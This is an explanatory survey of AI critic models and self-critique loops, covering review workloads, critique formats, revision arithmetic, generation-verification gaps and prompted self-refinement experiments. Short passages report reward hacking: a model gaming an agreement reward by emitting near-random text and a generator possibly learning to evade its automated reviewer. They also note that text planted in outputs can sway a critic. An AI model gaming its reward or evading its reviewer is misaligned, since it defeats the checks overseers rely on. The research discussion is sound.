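# Language models as critics: separate critic models and self-critique

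## What critics and self-critique loops are

A language-model critic is a model that receives a task and a proposed answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The model that produced the answer is the generator. When one model does both jobs, researchers call this self-critique. A separate critic has different weights from the generator. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Developers use critics to improve an answer before a user sees it, to choose between several attempts, to produce a training signal, and to point human reviewers to possible mistakes.

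The case for critics starts from a shortage of human judgement. Much of the behaviour of current assistants comes from human ratings of model outputs. The fullest version of this is dense human supervision, in which a person labels or corrects every output, or every step of it. That becomes too expensive at the volume models now produce.

The strain is clearest in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the share of code changes that the company attributed to AI rose from near zero to about 90 per cent. The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company did not have to undo or repair more changes than before, so by those two measures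 the lighter review did no damage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at another large software company, with gloomier results. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22 per cent found it easier. Forty per cent of them reported a rise in subtly incorrect code, and 26 per cent reported a fall.

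Giving people more time does not fully solve the problem, because some errors are hard to see. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about fifty minutes per item. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the ChatGPT of the time did on the same task. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

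### Critiques, verdicts and scores

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In one of their examples, a word problem, razors come four to a pack at $4 a pack, and a customer with a $2 coupon buys one pack and gets a second free. The generator charged for both packs and got 75 cents a razor. The critique points out that the second pack was free, so the eight razors cost $2, or 25 cents each, and it ends with the judgement "incorrect".

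That critique contains an analysis that identifies the mistake and a verdict that one exists. Luo and colleagues compared the verdicts with known answers but did not score the analyses, a common way to save effort in this field. A critic can therefore score well on such a test by giving correct verdicts, even if its explanations are poor.

A scalar reward carries even less information because it is a single number for the whole output. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example of one comment that calls a response correct but redundant and another that calls a response compact but full of typos. Both comments might become a reward of 0.8. *Text2Grad* (2025) points out that the number also doesn't show where the error is.

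How much does the lost detail matter? Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, measured it on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model that they had already trained on mathematics. On about 29 per cent of the training questions the model failed all four of its attempts. They then asked it to revise those failures with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback on the failed answer | Share of these questions that the model then solved |
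|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.05% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 6.88% |
| A step-by-step critique by a model | 55.37% |

The first two kinds of feedback came from an answer key. The critiques did not require worked human solutions, but they could include the corrected step as well as identify the error, so the large gap combines the effects of identifying errors and showing how to fix them.

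Zhang and colleagues add an idealised argument for why locating an error helps so much. Suppose a solution has *L* steps, with *S* options at each. A generator that receives only a verdict on the finished solution may have to search on the order of *S*^*L* sequences. If a critique correctly identifies the first wrong step every time, the generator can repair the steps one by one, and the search shrinks to about *S* × *L*. With ten steps and five options, that is about fifty tries instead of almost ten million.

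### The loop

The basic procedure has three stages, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call initial response, feedback and refinement:

1. The generator receives a task *x* and writes an output *y*.
2. The critic receives *x* and *y* and writes a critique *c*.
3. The generator receives *x*, *y* and *c* and writes a revised output *y′*.

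The system can then replace *y* with *y′* and repeat the process until the critic reports no more flaws or the budget runs out. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, uses one prompted model for all three stages. Some systems skip the written critique and just prompt the model for a better answer. Others criticise each reasoning step while the generator is still working.

The loop can fail at the critic or at the generator. The critic may miss a real flaw, which lowers its recall (the share of real flaws it finds). It may also report a flaw that does not exist, which lowers its precision (the share of reported flaws that are real). The generator may then ignore a valid criticism, or follow a false one and make a correct answer wrong.

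Many systems use structured critiques, with fixed parts that a program can process. In OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide to automated review with the company's coding agent, each finding has a title, an explanation, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 to 3, and a file and line range. The review ends with an overall verdict that the change is correct or incorrect. The format has no separate field for a fix, so any suggested fix has to go in the explanation.

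Such a critique might examine the short faulty program below. The function should open only files inside the directory `/safedir`.

```python
1  import os
2  def open_safe(path):
3      full = os.path.abspath(path)
4      if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
5          raise PermissionError(path)
6      return open(full)
```

A structured critique of it, with a repair field added, might run as follows.

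| Location | Explanation | Severity | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 4 | The test compares characters and ignores directory boundaries. `/safedir_old/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so it passes. | High | Compare whole path components with `os.path.commonpath`. |
| Line 3 | `abspath` does not follow symbolic links (files that redirect to other files). A link inside `/safedir` can lead to any file on the machine. | High | Resolve links first with `os.path.realpath`. |

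The generator receives the task, the program and this table, and writes a revision:

```python
1  import os
2  def open_safe(path):
3      root = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
4      full = os.path.realpath(path)
5      if os.path.commonpath([full, root]) != root:
6          raise PermissionError(path)
7      return open(full)
```

The flaws come from McAleese and colleagues' example of a critique by CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find bugs. CriticGPT's comment identified both flaws and recommended `commonpath`. But `commonpath` only compares text, so a generator that made only that change could leave the symbolic-link flaw in place. In the revision above, an attacker could still swap the file for a link between the check on line 5 and the opening on line 7, so a critic that reported no flaws would be wrong.

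A model can also get one part of a structured critique right and another wrong. In *RepoDebug* (2025), a test of debugging across whole code repositories, models were generally worse at stating where an error was than at producing a plausible fix, and they tended to report more errors than existed. OpenAI's review prompt instructs the model to check line numbers with its tools and warns that comments with wrong line numbers will fail. Severity ratings let a system discard minor findings. On GitHub, Codex posts only findings of priority 0 or 1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

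### What people use critiques for

Revision at run time improves one output but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may make the same mistake again. The main distinction in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is between feedback that redirects a single attempt and feedback that changes the model through training. In the paper's example, a coding agent trying to fix a reported bug writes a patch, runs the tests, uses the error messages to criticise the patch, and revises it. The feedback affects future tasks only if developers later collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them.

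A critic's verdicts can also help decide which answers to keep when the generator writes many answers to one question. *RefCritic* (2025) uses one trained critic both to guide revisions and to improve a majority vote over many answers. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish selection from self-correction, because selection changes no answer and works only if the generator already produces right answers reasonably often. Revision can in principle produce an answer that appeared in none of the first attempts.

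Critiques can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. GRPO, the algorithm on which Zhang and colleagues build, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 average 0.25, so the right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In that case, Zhang and colleagues have the model use critiques to revise its failed answers. Any successful revision joins the group, so the rewards differ again and the model can learn from the question.

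When there is no answer key, the reward often comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the model on those comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. The model can then score new outputs without further human work. A critic can also supply the reward if the system converts its final verdict into one. In both cases, training pushes the generator toward outputs that are predicted to match human judgement, even where the prediction is wrong.

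Finally, a critic's findings can go to a person, who has to check them and make the decision. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked how they respond to AI-written review comments, 89 per cent said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Using AI review was also not associated with less difficulty keeping up, although busy reviewers may be more likely to use it. Counting only the human labels that a critic replaces therefore overstates how much human work it saves, because people also spend time on its comments.

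### Degrees of separation

The distinction between self-critique and a separate critic is less sharp than the terms suggest. The critic is least separate when a model critiques its own answer in the same conversation, where it can still see its earlier reasoning and may keep relying on the assumption that caused the error.

In fresh-context review, the same model sees only the task and the output, not the reasoning that produced the output. *LOCI* (2026) applies a similar principle to questions about images. One agent writes code that crops the picture, and a critic judges whether the crop contains enough evidence. The designers withheld the first agent's reasoning from the critic because a critic with the generator's biases may overlook the generator's errors. A fresh context only partly solves this problem, because biases in the model's weights remain.

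A critic and generator differ more when they share a base but are trained differently. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions in its study started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights, but then went through different training, which makes CriticGPT a separate critic. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later code reviewer and the Codex generator as the same underlying model with different tasks. Judged by weights, the reviewer's critique of Codex-written code is self-critique, even though OpenAI's prompt attributes the change to "another engineer".

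A critic from another model family, with its own base model and training data, shares the least with the generator. Kamoi and colleagues found that most studies up to 2024 that used different models either had small, specially trained critics correct large commercial generators or had several comparable models debate. Models from different families are still only partly independent, since developers train on much of the same public text. Tayal and colleagues warn that models with shared biases will mostly confirm one another. An outside critic may also be stronger than the generator, in which case a better result after its critique is weak evidence that independence helps.

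### Where the signal comes from

The quality of a critique depends on the information available to the critic. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) defines intrinsic self-correction as a setting in which one model generates, criticises and revises an answer without tools, human feedback or oracle labels (knowledge of the correct answer). Because all the information comes from the model, this is the cleanest test of whether it can find its own mistakes. It also has the most obvious limit, since a model that lacks a fact cannot supply it by rereading its answer.

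Tools give the critic new information. A code interpreter shows whether a program runs, a test suite shows whether it behaves as intended, and a search engine shows whether a source supports a claim. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that divides a program into blocks and uses a debugger to track the values of variables as the program runs. The critic still has to interpret this output, and Tayal and colleagues note that a model may blame the wrong cause even when the error report is accurate. Tests also depend on people, who usually have to write them or at least state what the program should do.

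Answer keys give the strongest signal, but they also lead to the most misleading experiments. If an experimenter stops the loop as soon as the answer matches the key, revision can turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse. Kamoi and colleagues class such designs as unrealistic, since a user who had the key would not need the model. They also object to a subtler design that lets the generator use a search engine for the revision but not for the first answer, because the improvement may come from the search engine.

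People can supply the signal directly, by writing or correcting the critique, or long before the loop runs, by helping to train the critic. CriticGPT can review a new program without a human label, but contractors planted bugs and rated critiques to train it. Such a critic saves people from labeling each new output, but that saving has to be weighed against the effort of training it.

### Three meanings of robustness

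Researchers who claim that critics make models more "robust" use the word in at least three senses. Most often, they mean that fewer errors go undetected on hard or unfamiliar tasks. Early evidence gave some reason for caution about this claim. Luo and colleagues found that 2023 models judged answers least accurately on the questions where their own answers were most uncertain, which is where a user would most want a second opinion.

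Another meaning is resistance to adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to draw out harmful or forbidden output. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, mainly concerns this kind of resistance. Using a critic also adds a vulnerability, because an attacker can put text into an output to sway the critic.

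The last meaning is resistance to reward hacking, where a model scores well on its training signal without doing what its designers intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator which over-optimises for an automated check may learn to produce overly cautious or stylised output. They also watch for signs that Codex is learning to evade its own reviewer. They don't measure this directly, and instead compare how often the reviewer raises useful points about Codex-written and human-written code.

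A critic can be robust in one of these senses and weak in another. A critic that misses 5 per cent of errors may be good enough to help a human reviewer, but it needs to be more reliable when used as a source of reward. Training makes the generator produce wrongly rewarded outputs more often, so the errors the critic misses can come to make up a large share of what the generator writes.

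## What theory says about a model checking its own work

### When revision pays

A round of critique and revision raises accuracy only if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose the generator answers a share *A* of questions correctly. The critic flags a share *r* of the wrong answers (its recall), and the generator repairs a share *f* of those. The critic also raises a false alarm on a share *a* of the right answers, and the generator turns a share *d* of those into wrong ones. If answers without a flag stay as they are, then:

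change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *r* × *f* − *A* × *a* × *d*

When *r* = *f* = *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, criticism raises the accuracy of a generator that is right half the time by 10 points. Of 100 answers, 50 are wrong. The critic flags 25 of them, and the generator repairs 12.5. The critic also flags 5 of the 50 right answers, and the generator spoils 2.5. With a generator that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same critic lowers accuracy by 2 points. It flags 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, and the generator repairs 2.5 and spoils 4.5.

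Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy, *rf* / (*rf* + *ad*), which is about 83 per cent here. Above that, revision lowers accuracy. Equivalently, revision raises accuracy when the critic's precision exceeds *d* / (*d* + *f*), or one half in this example. The critic's precision is 83 per cent on the weaker generator (25 of 30 flags correct) but only 36 per cent on the stronger one (5 of 14), because the stronger one makes fewer errors to catch and produces more right answers to flag by mistake. To break even, the critic's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, and to about 0.5 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy.

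If the rates stayed the same in every round, repeating the loop would move any generator toward 83 per cent. The weaker generator would go from 50 to 60 to 67 per cent, and the stronger one from 90 to 88 to 87. Real loops probably gain less in later rounds, because the remaining errors are disproportionately ones the critic missed or the generator couldn't repair.

### The generation-verification gap

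The hope for self-critique usually rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they could measure, the generation-verification gap. For a generator *G* and a verifier *V*, which may be the same model:

gap(*G*, *V*) = *J*(*G* weighted by *V*'s scores) − *J*(*G*)

Here *J* is average quality, or accuracy when questions have right answers. In the simplest case, the generator writes many answers to each question, the verifier discards those it scores poorly, and the gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A relative version divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement.

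A positive gap doesn't guarantee that revision will help. If the generator gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, discarding the answers flagged by the critic in the example above leaves 81 right and 5 wrong out of 100. That is an accuracy of 94 per cent, so the gap is about +4 points, but revision with the same critic lowered accuracy by 2 points. Revision can do worse because it may overwrite the only right answer, while plenty of others remain when a filter wrongly discards one. A yes-or-no filter improves accuracy whenever *r* is greater than *a*.

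Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once, for instance by giving reasons and a score from 1 to 10. The researchers needed answer keys to measure the gap, but the models did not have them. The reported results use the cut-off scores that worked best, which makes the models look somewhat better than they are.

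On mathematics problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. The smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all methods, even though they got a fair number of answers right. With reasoned scores, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and made the generator stronger, the gap shrank. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because even with constant *r* and *a*, the critic above has a gap of 14 points when the generator is 50 per cent accurate and 4 points when it is 90 per cent accurate. They also attribute the drop to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect. If so, *r* falls as *A* rises, and a calculation with constant rates overestimates the gap for strong generators.

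The gap nearly vanished in two places, as these results for Qwen-2 models show:

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia questions came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers. Song and colleagues expected no gap on these, since a model that never learned a fact has no more information when it checks an answer than when it writes one. The sudoku result surprised them, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. They guess that checking still takes some reasoning, and that smaller models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

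Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can recognise facts better than they can produce them, but only at a certain stage of learning. The researchers had models invent 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, so the right answers were known without human labels. They then trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

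Commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted a right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent. The gap between producing and checking scores remained when the model used more reasoning effort.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap for trivia because their models had seen those facts often enough for it to close. Accuracies of 14 to 41 per cent make this explanation doubtful. The results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, including the right one, whereas Song and colleagues' models judged only answers they had written themselves. Recognising a right answer doesn't help a filter if the model never writes that answer. A model may also be worse at rejecting its own mistakes than someone else's.

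Recognition alone is also a poor basis for revision. If GPT-5.4's rates for basketball scores carried over to its own answers, *r* would be 0.88 and *a* would be 0.2. At 50 per cent accuracy, revision would then help only if *f* were at least 23 per cent of *d*. This threshold is low, but a model that cannot recall a score has little chance of correcting its answer, and would do better to withhold the answer or look up the score.

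### Can a model learn anything by rereading itself?

A model that rereads its own answer consults no new source, so it is tempting to conclude that revision cannot help. The formal basis for this argument is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, according to which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Let *T* be the correct answer, *M* the model's weights together with the question, and *Y′* the revised answer. The model computes *Y′* from *M* and from random choices that have nothing to do with *T*. Therefore:

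*I*(*T*; *Y′*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *M*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The inequality is correct, but it limits the revision to the information in *M*, not to the information in the first answer. If the reviser saw only the first answer, its revision could never be more informative, but it also has the question and the weights. Mutual information does not account for how much computation it takes to use the available information. For example, a sudoku's clues completely determine its solution, but a hasty solver can still get it wrong.

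Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, base their reply on this difference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the most likely next token does not always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with "Since" with probability 0.6 and with "Let" with probability 0.4. After "Since" it splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.3. After "Let" it follows one continuation 90 per cent of the time, so that answer has probability 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with "Since" and misses the most likely answer. It could find that answer by comparing the probabilities of complete answers, which requires no new information.

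Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model toward the answers it rates highest. The main rating they use is the probability the model assigns to the complete answer. A model can easily compute this probability for an answer it already has, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method stays fast as answers get longer.

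Sampling can find the best answer only if the model sometimes writes it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most probable answer. If *p* is one in 20 on every question, for example, the coefficient is 20. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and computes their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Training that explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

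In their experiments, mostly on small open models, each model wrote up to 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task. The results were more mixed against greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. Some models got worse with more samples, either because their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness or because the rule favoured short answers with too little working. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on its own answers, selected without an answer key, raised its accuracy on the MATH problems by 19 per cent relative to greedy decoding. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best checkpoint of each training run.

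These results counter the claim that a model can't improve without new information. They don't show that written critiques produce improvement, because Huang and colleagues didn't test any model as a judge of its own answers. The theorems are also about the most probable answer, and whether that answer is correct has to be tested separately.

Training a model to agree with itself can break the link between agreement and correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model without an answer key by rewarding each answer that matched the majority of 32 attempts. On three training sets, accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak, and early progress kept pace with training on correct answers. On the largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write near-random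 text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward for agreement. Shafayat and colleagues propose stopping early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of questions with known answers.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had selected themselves, the generation-verification gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and the models' answers became less varied. After training, a model given many attempts at a question was less likely to get it right at least once, possibly because the selection had discarded rare correct answers.

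### When a second critic helps

If one critic misses too much, an obvious remedy is to add another. The benefit depends on whether the two miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses a share *m* of them, and let *q* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same flaws. Then:

share that both miss = *m*² + *q* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two critics each miss 40 per cent of flaws (*m* = 0.4) and their misses are independent, both miss 16 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28 per cent. Out of every 100 flaws, the second critic then finds 12 that the first missed, instead of 24.

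A second critic also adds false alarms. In the table below, each critic has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the correlation is the same for misses and false alarms, and *f* and *d* remain 0.5.

| Rule for revising | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Change at 50% accuracy (points) | Change at 90% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 60% | 10% | +12.5 | −1.5 |
| Either critic objects, independent | 84% | 19% | +16.3 | −4.4 |
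| Either critic objects, correlation 0.5 | 72% | 14.5% | +14.4 | −2.9 |
| Both critics object, independent | 36% | 1% | +8.8 | +1.4 |
| Both critics object, correlation 0.5 | 48% | 5.5% | +10.6 | −0.1 |

The weaker generator does best when it acts on every objection. The stronger one improves only if it acts solely on objections that both critics raise, and the critics make their mistakes independently. When the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the gain disappears because they too often raise the same false alarms.

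Different prompts can make one model's checks somewhat independent of each other. Song and colleagues found that a model's scores under different verification methods were only weakly correlated. When they combined three methods and kept only answers that passed all of them, the gap for the largest Qwen-2 model rose from at most 2.5 points to 3.7.

Models from different companies also share some errors. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market data, where each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and found that their failures coincided at over twice the chance rate. The overlap may still be small. If each model failed 10 per cent of the time and their failures coincided at exactly twice the chance rate, both would fail on 2 per cent of questions, a correlation of only 0.11. One model would still be right on 80 per cent of the questions that the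 other got wrong. These were failures to answer or verify factual questions, and critics of longer work may share more or fewer errors.

### A spectral account of the blind spot

Some models correct an error when it comes from someone else but fail to correct the same error in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this failure the self-correction blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive it from the mathematics of text generation.

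Petrova and Vejsiu treat the model's internal state as a list of numbers that changes with each new token, and an error as a small disturbance of that state. For each step, a matrix describes how a disturbance before the step affects the state after it. The product of these matrices, *F*, describes the effect over the whole text. The spectral radius of *F*, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which *F* stretches or shrinks certain directions. If ρ is below 1, applying *F* repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero. Their main theorem states that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own errors then persist and distort the probabilities it would need to detect them.

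The theorem assumes that the matrices are bounded, that the largest eigenvalue is unique, and that the state at each token equals the state at the previous token plus an update. Standard transformers, the design behind most current language models, don't meet the last assumption. They add updates to the state from layer to layer at a single token, and use a separate mechanism, attention, to carry information between tokens.

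The proof also relies on several assumptions that Petrova and Vejsiu do not list. It treats an error from outside as fixed text, to which *F* does not apply, and the model's own error as a disturbance that *F* amplifies. But a model reads its own earlier tokens back as text too. The proof therefore assumes the difference between the two kinds of error that the theorem is supposed to explain. It also assumes that a model can detect and revise an error whose influence fades, although fading could just as well make the error harder to notice.

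Using the spectral radius also poses a mathematical problem, because it describes what happens when *F* acts many times, but a text passes through *F* once. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as large.

A further theorem is meant to explain why adding the word "Wait" after an error often prompts a model to correct it. Under this theorem, such a marker works if its relative effect on the state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ). The proof derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be below this value, and then reverses it without a valid argument. When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any marker would exceed it, and Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the condition is then vacuous. By their own theory, only models with ρ above 1 have a blind spot. To show that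 "Wait" meets the condition, they use ρ = 0.95, although their estimates for the affected models are all above 1.

The paper's measurements give the theory little independent support. Two text models with estimated ρ of 1.31 and 1.22 had blind-spot rates above 60 per cent, and two with 0.81 and 0.74 had rates below 10 per cent. But only the two with low rates had been trained with reinforcement learning, so training history predicts the same split. The paper also reports a rate of 64.5 per cent across these four models without any intervention, but its individual rates average 36 per cent.

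*Self-Correction Bench* offers a simpler explanation based on training data. Almost all examples written by reasoning models contain words such as "Wait" that mark a correction. Models that saw few such examples rarely produce these words after their own errors, though they do when they assess someone else's. This account fits the effect of "Wait" without any claim about eigenvalues. The blind spot is only partial, even in models without special training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that such models often recovered from errors planted in their own reasoning.

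### Why the rates have to be measured

The break-even formula holds exactly for a single experiment, but it does not give the values of *r*, *f*, *a* or *d*, and neither does a change in overall accuracy. One system may gain 2 points by repairing 3 answers in every 100 and spoiling 1, while another gains the same 2 points by repairing 12 and spoiling 10. The second system would be much riskier to use with a stronger generator, and only comparing each answer before and after revision can distinguish the two.

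Even that comparison can mislead if a program marks the answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that revision can change whether a program is able to extract the final answer from a model's text, even if the reasoning does not improve. For example, a model may run out of space on its first attempt and finish on its second. Suppose 70 answers in 100 are right but the program cannot read 10 of those. If revision only makes those 10 readable, measured accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent and *f* appears to be above zero, although the model has corrected nothing. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect in training, where two of their models improved by more than the generation-verification gap could explain, because they had learned the required answer format.

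Rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. A critic's recall on bugs that people planted may differ from its recall on the generator's own bugs, and two critics may miss different arithmetic slips but both miss the same error about a software library. An experiment to predict whether revision will help therefore has to use the same generator, critic and kind of task as the intended deployment. It also has to record, for each answer, whether it was right, whether the critic flagged it, and whether it was right and readable after revision.

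## Experiments with prompted self-critique

In the simplest experiments on self-critique, researchers prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answers without training it to do so. The first results were encouraging, but later teams repeated some of the same experiments and found that performance got worse. Much of the disagreement came from how each team set up the comparison.

### Self-Refine

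*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The only supervision was a few worked examples in the prompts for the first answer, the feedback and the revision. The examples of feedback pointed to a specific passage and proposed a concrete change. In one case, the model had written a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and should be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which it used in the revision. The model repeated the feedback and revision steps for at most four rounds, each time with all its earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt.

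GPT-4's results were as follows:

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | Judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code more readable | Judged quality | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a text around 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
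| Making code faster | Programs sped up | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics word problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average gain across all tasks and models was about 20 points, but it combines very different measures. The two dialogue scores measure how often judges preferred each reply, so they add up to 100, and a revision that was slightly better every time would win 100 to 0. The judges were either GPT-4 or Madaan and colleagues, who did not know which method had produced which output.

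On mathematics, the method improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points for any of the three models. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94 per cent of its solutions, although a quarter of all its solutions were wrong. Even if the other 6 per cent had all been wrong, it would have flagged at most 24 per cent of the wrong solutions. When the researchers used the answer key to restrict revision to wrong solutions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1 to 68.9 per cent and GPT-4's from 92.9 to 93.8 per cent.

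Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successful and 35 unsuccessful revisions of code and mathematics, and found that most failures came from poor feedback. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 per cent of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, the model mishandled good feedback.

Self-Refine calls the model several times per run, so its gains might come simply from making more attempts. To test this, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined ChatGPT output with four unrefined ones, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. This is some evidence that revision can improve outputs more than extra sampling does when people judge the results. But the unrefined outputs came from the same first prompt as the refined one, and that prompt turned out to be a weakness of the experiment.

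### Taking away the answer key

Researchers had reported large gains on reasoning tasks from two other 2023 methods, RCI and Reflexion, but both methods used correct answers to guide the self-correction loop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reproduced those gains in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then repeated the tests without giving the loop the correct answers. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

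| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

A self-critique loop that uses the answer key to stop once an answer is right cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, so even random guessing does well in it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a system that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 it reached with critiques, and GPT-4 to 91 per cent, well above the 85.5 it reached with critiques.

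Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on everyday knowledge questions fell so far that it must have abandoned about half or more of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, and that asking for criticism pushes the model toward one of them. Some prompts also presupposed an error. In one word problem, GPT-3.5 had to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When told to "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake and switched to a wrong answer.

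Neutral wording did not improve accuracy either. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo three different prompts, including one stating that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Its accuracy on word problems fell from 91.5 per cent to between 88 and 91. They tested this model on only 200 questions, so it lost between one and seven correct answers, which is weak evidence of harm. Llama-2, an open model, fell much further, from 62 per cent to between 30.5 and 58, depending on the prompt and the number of rounds.

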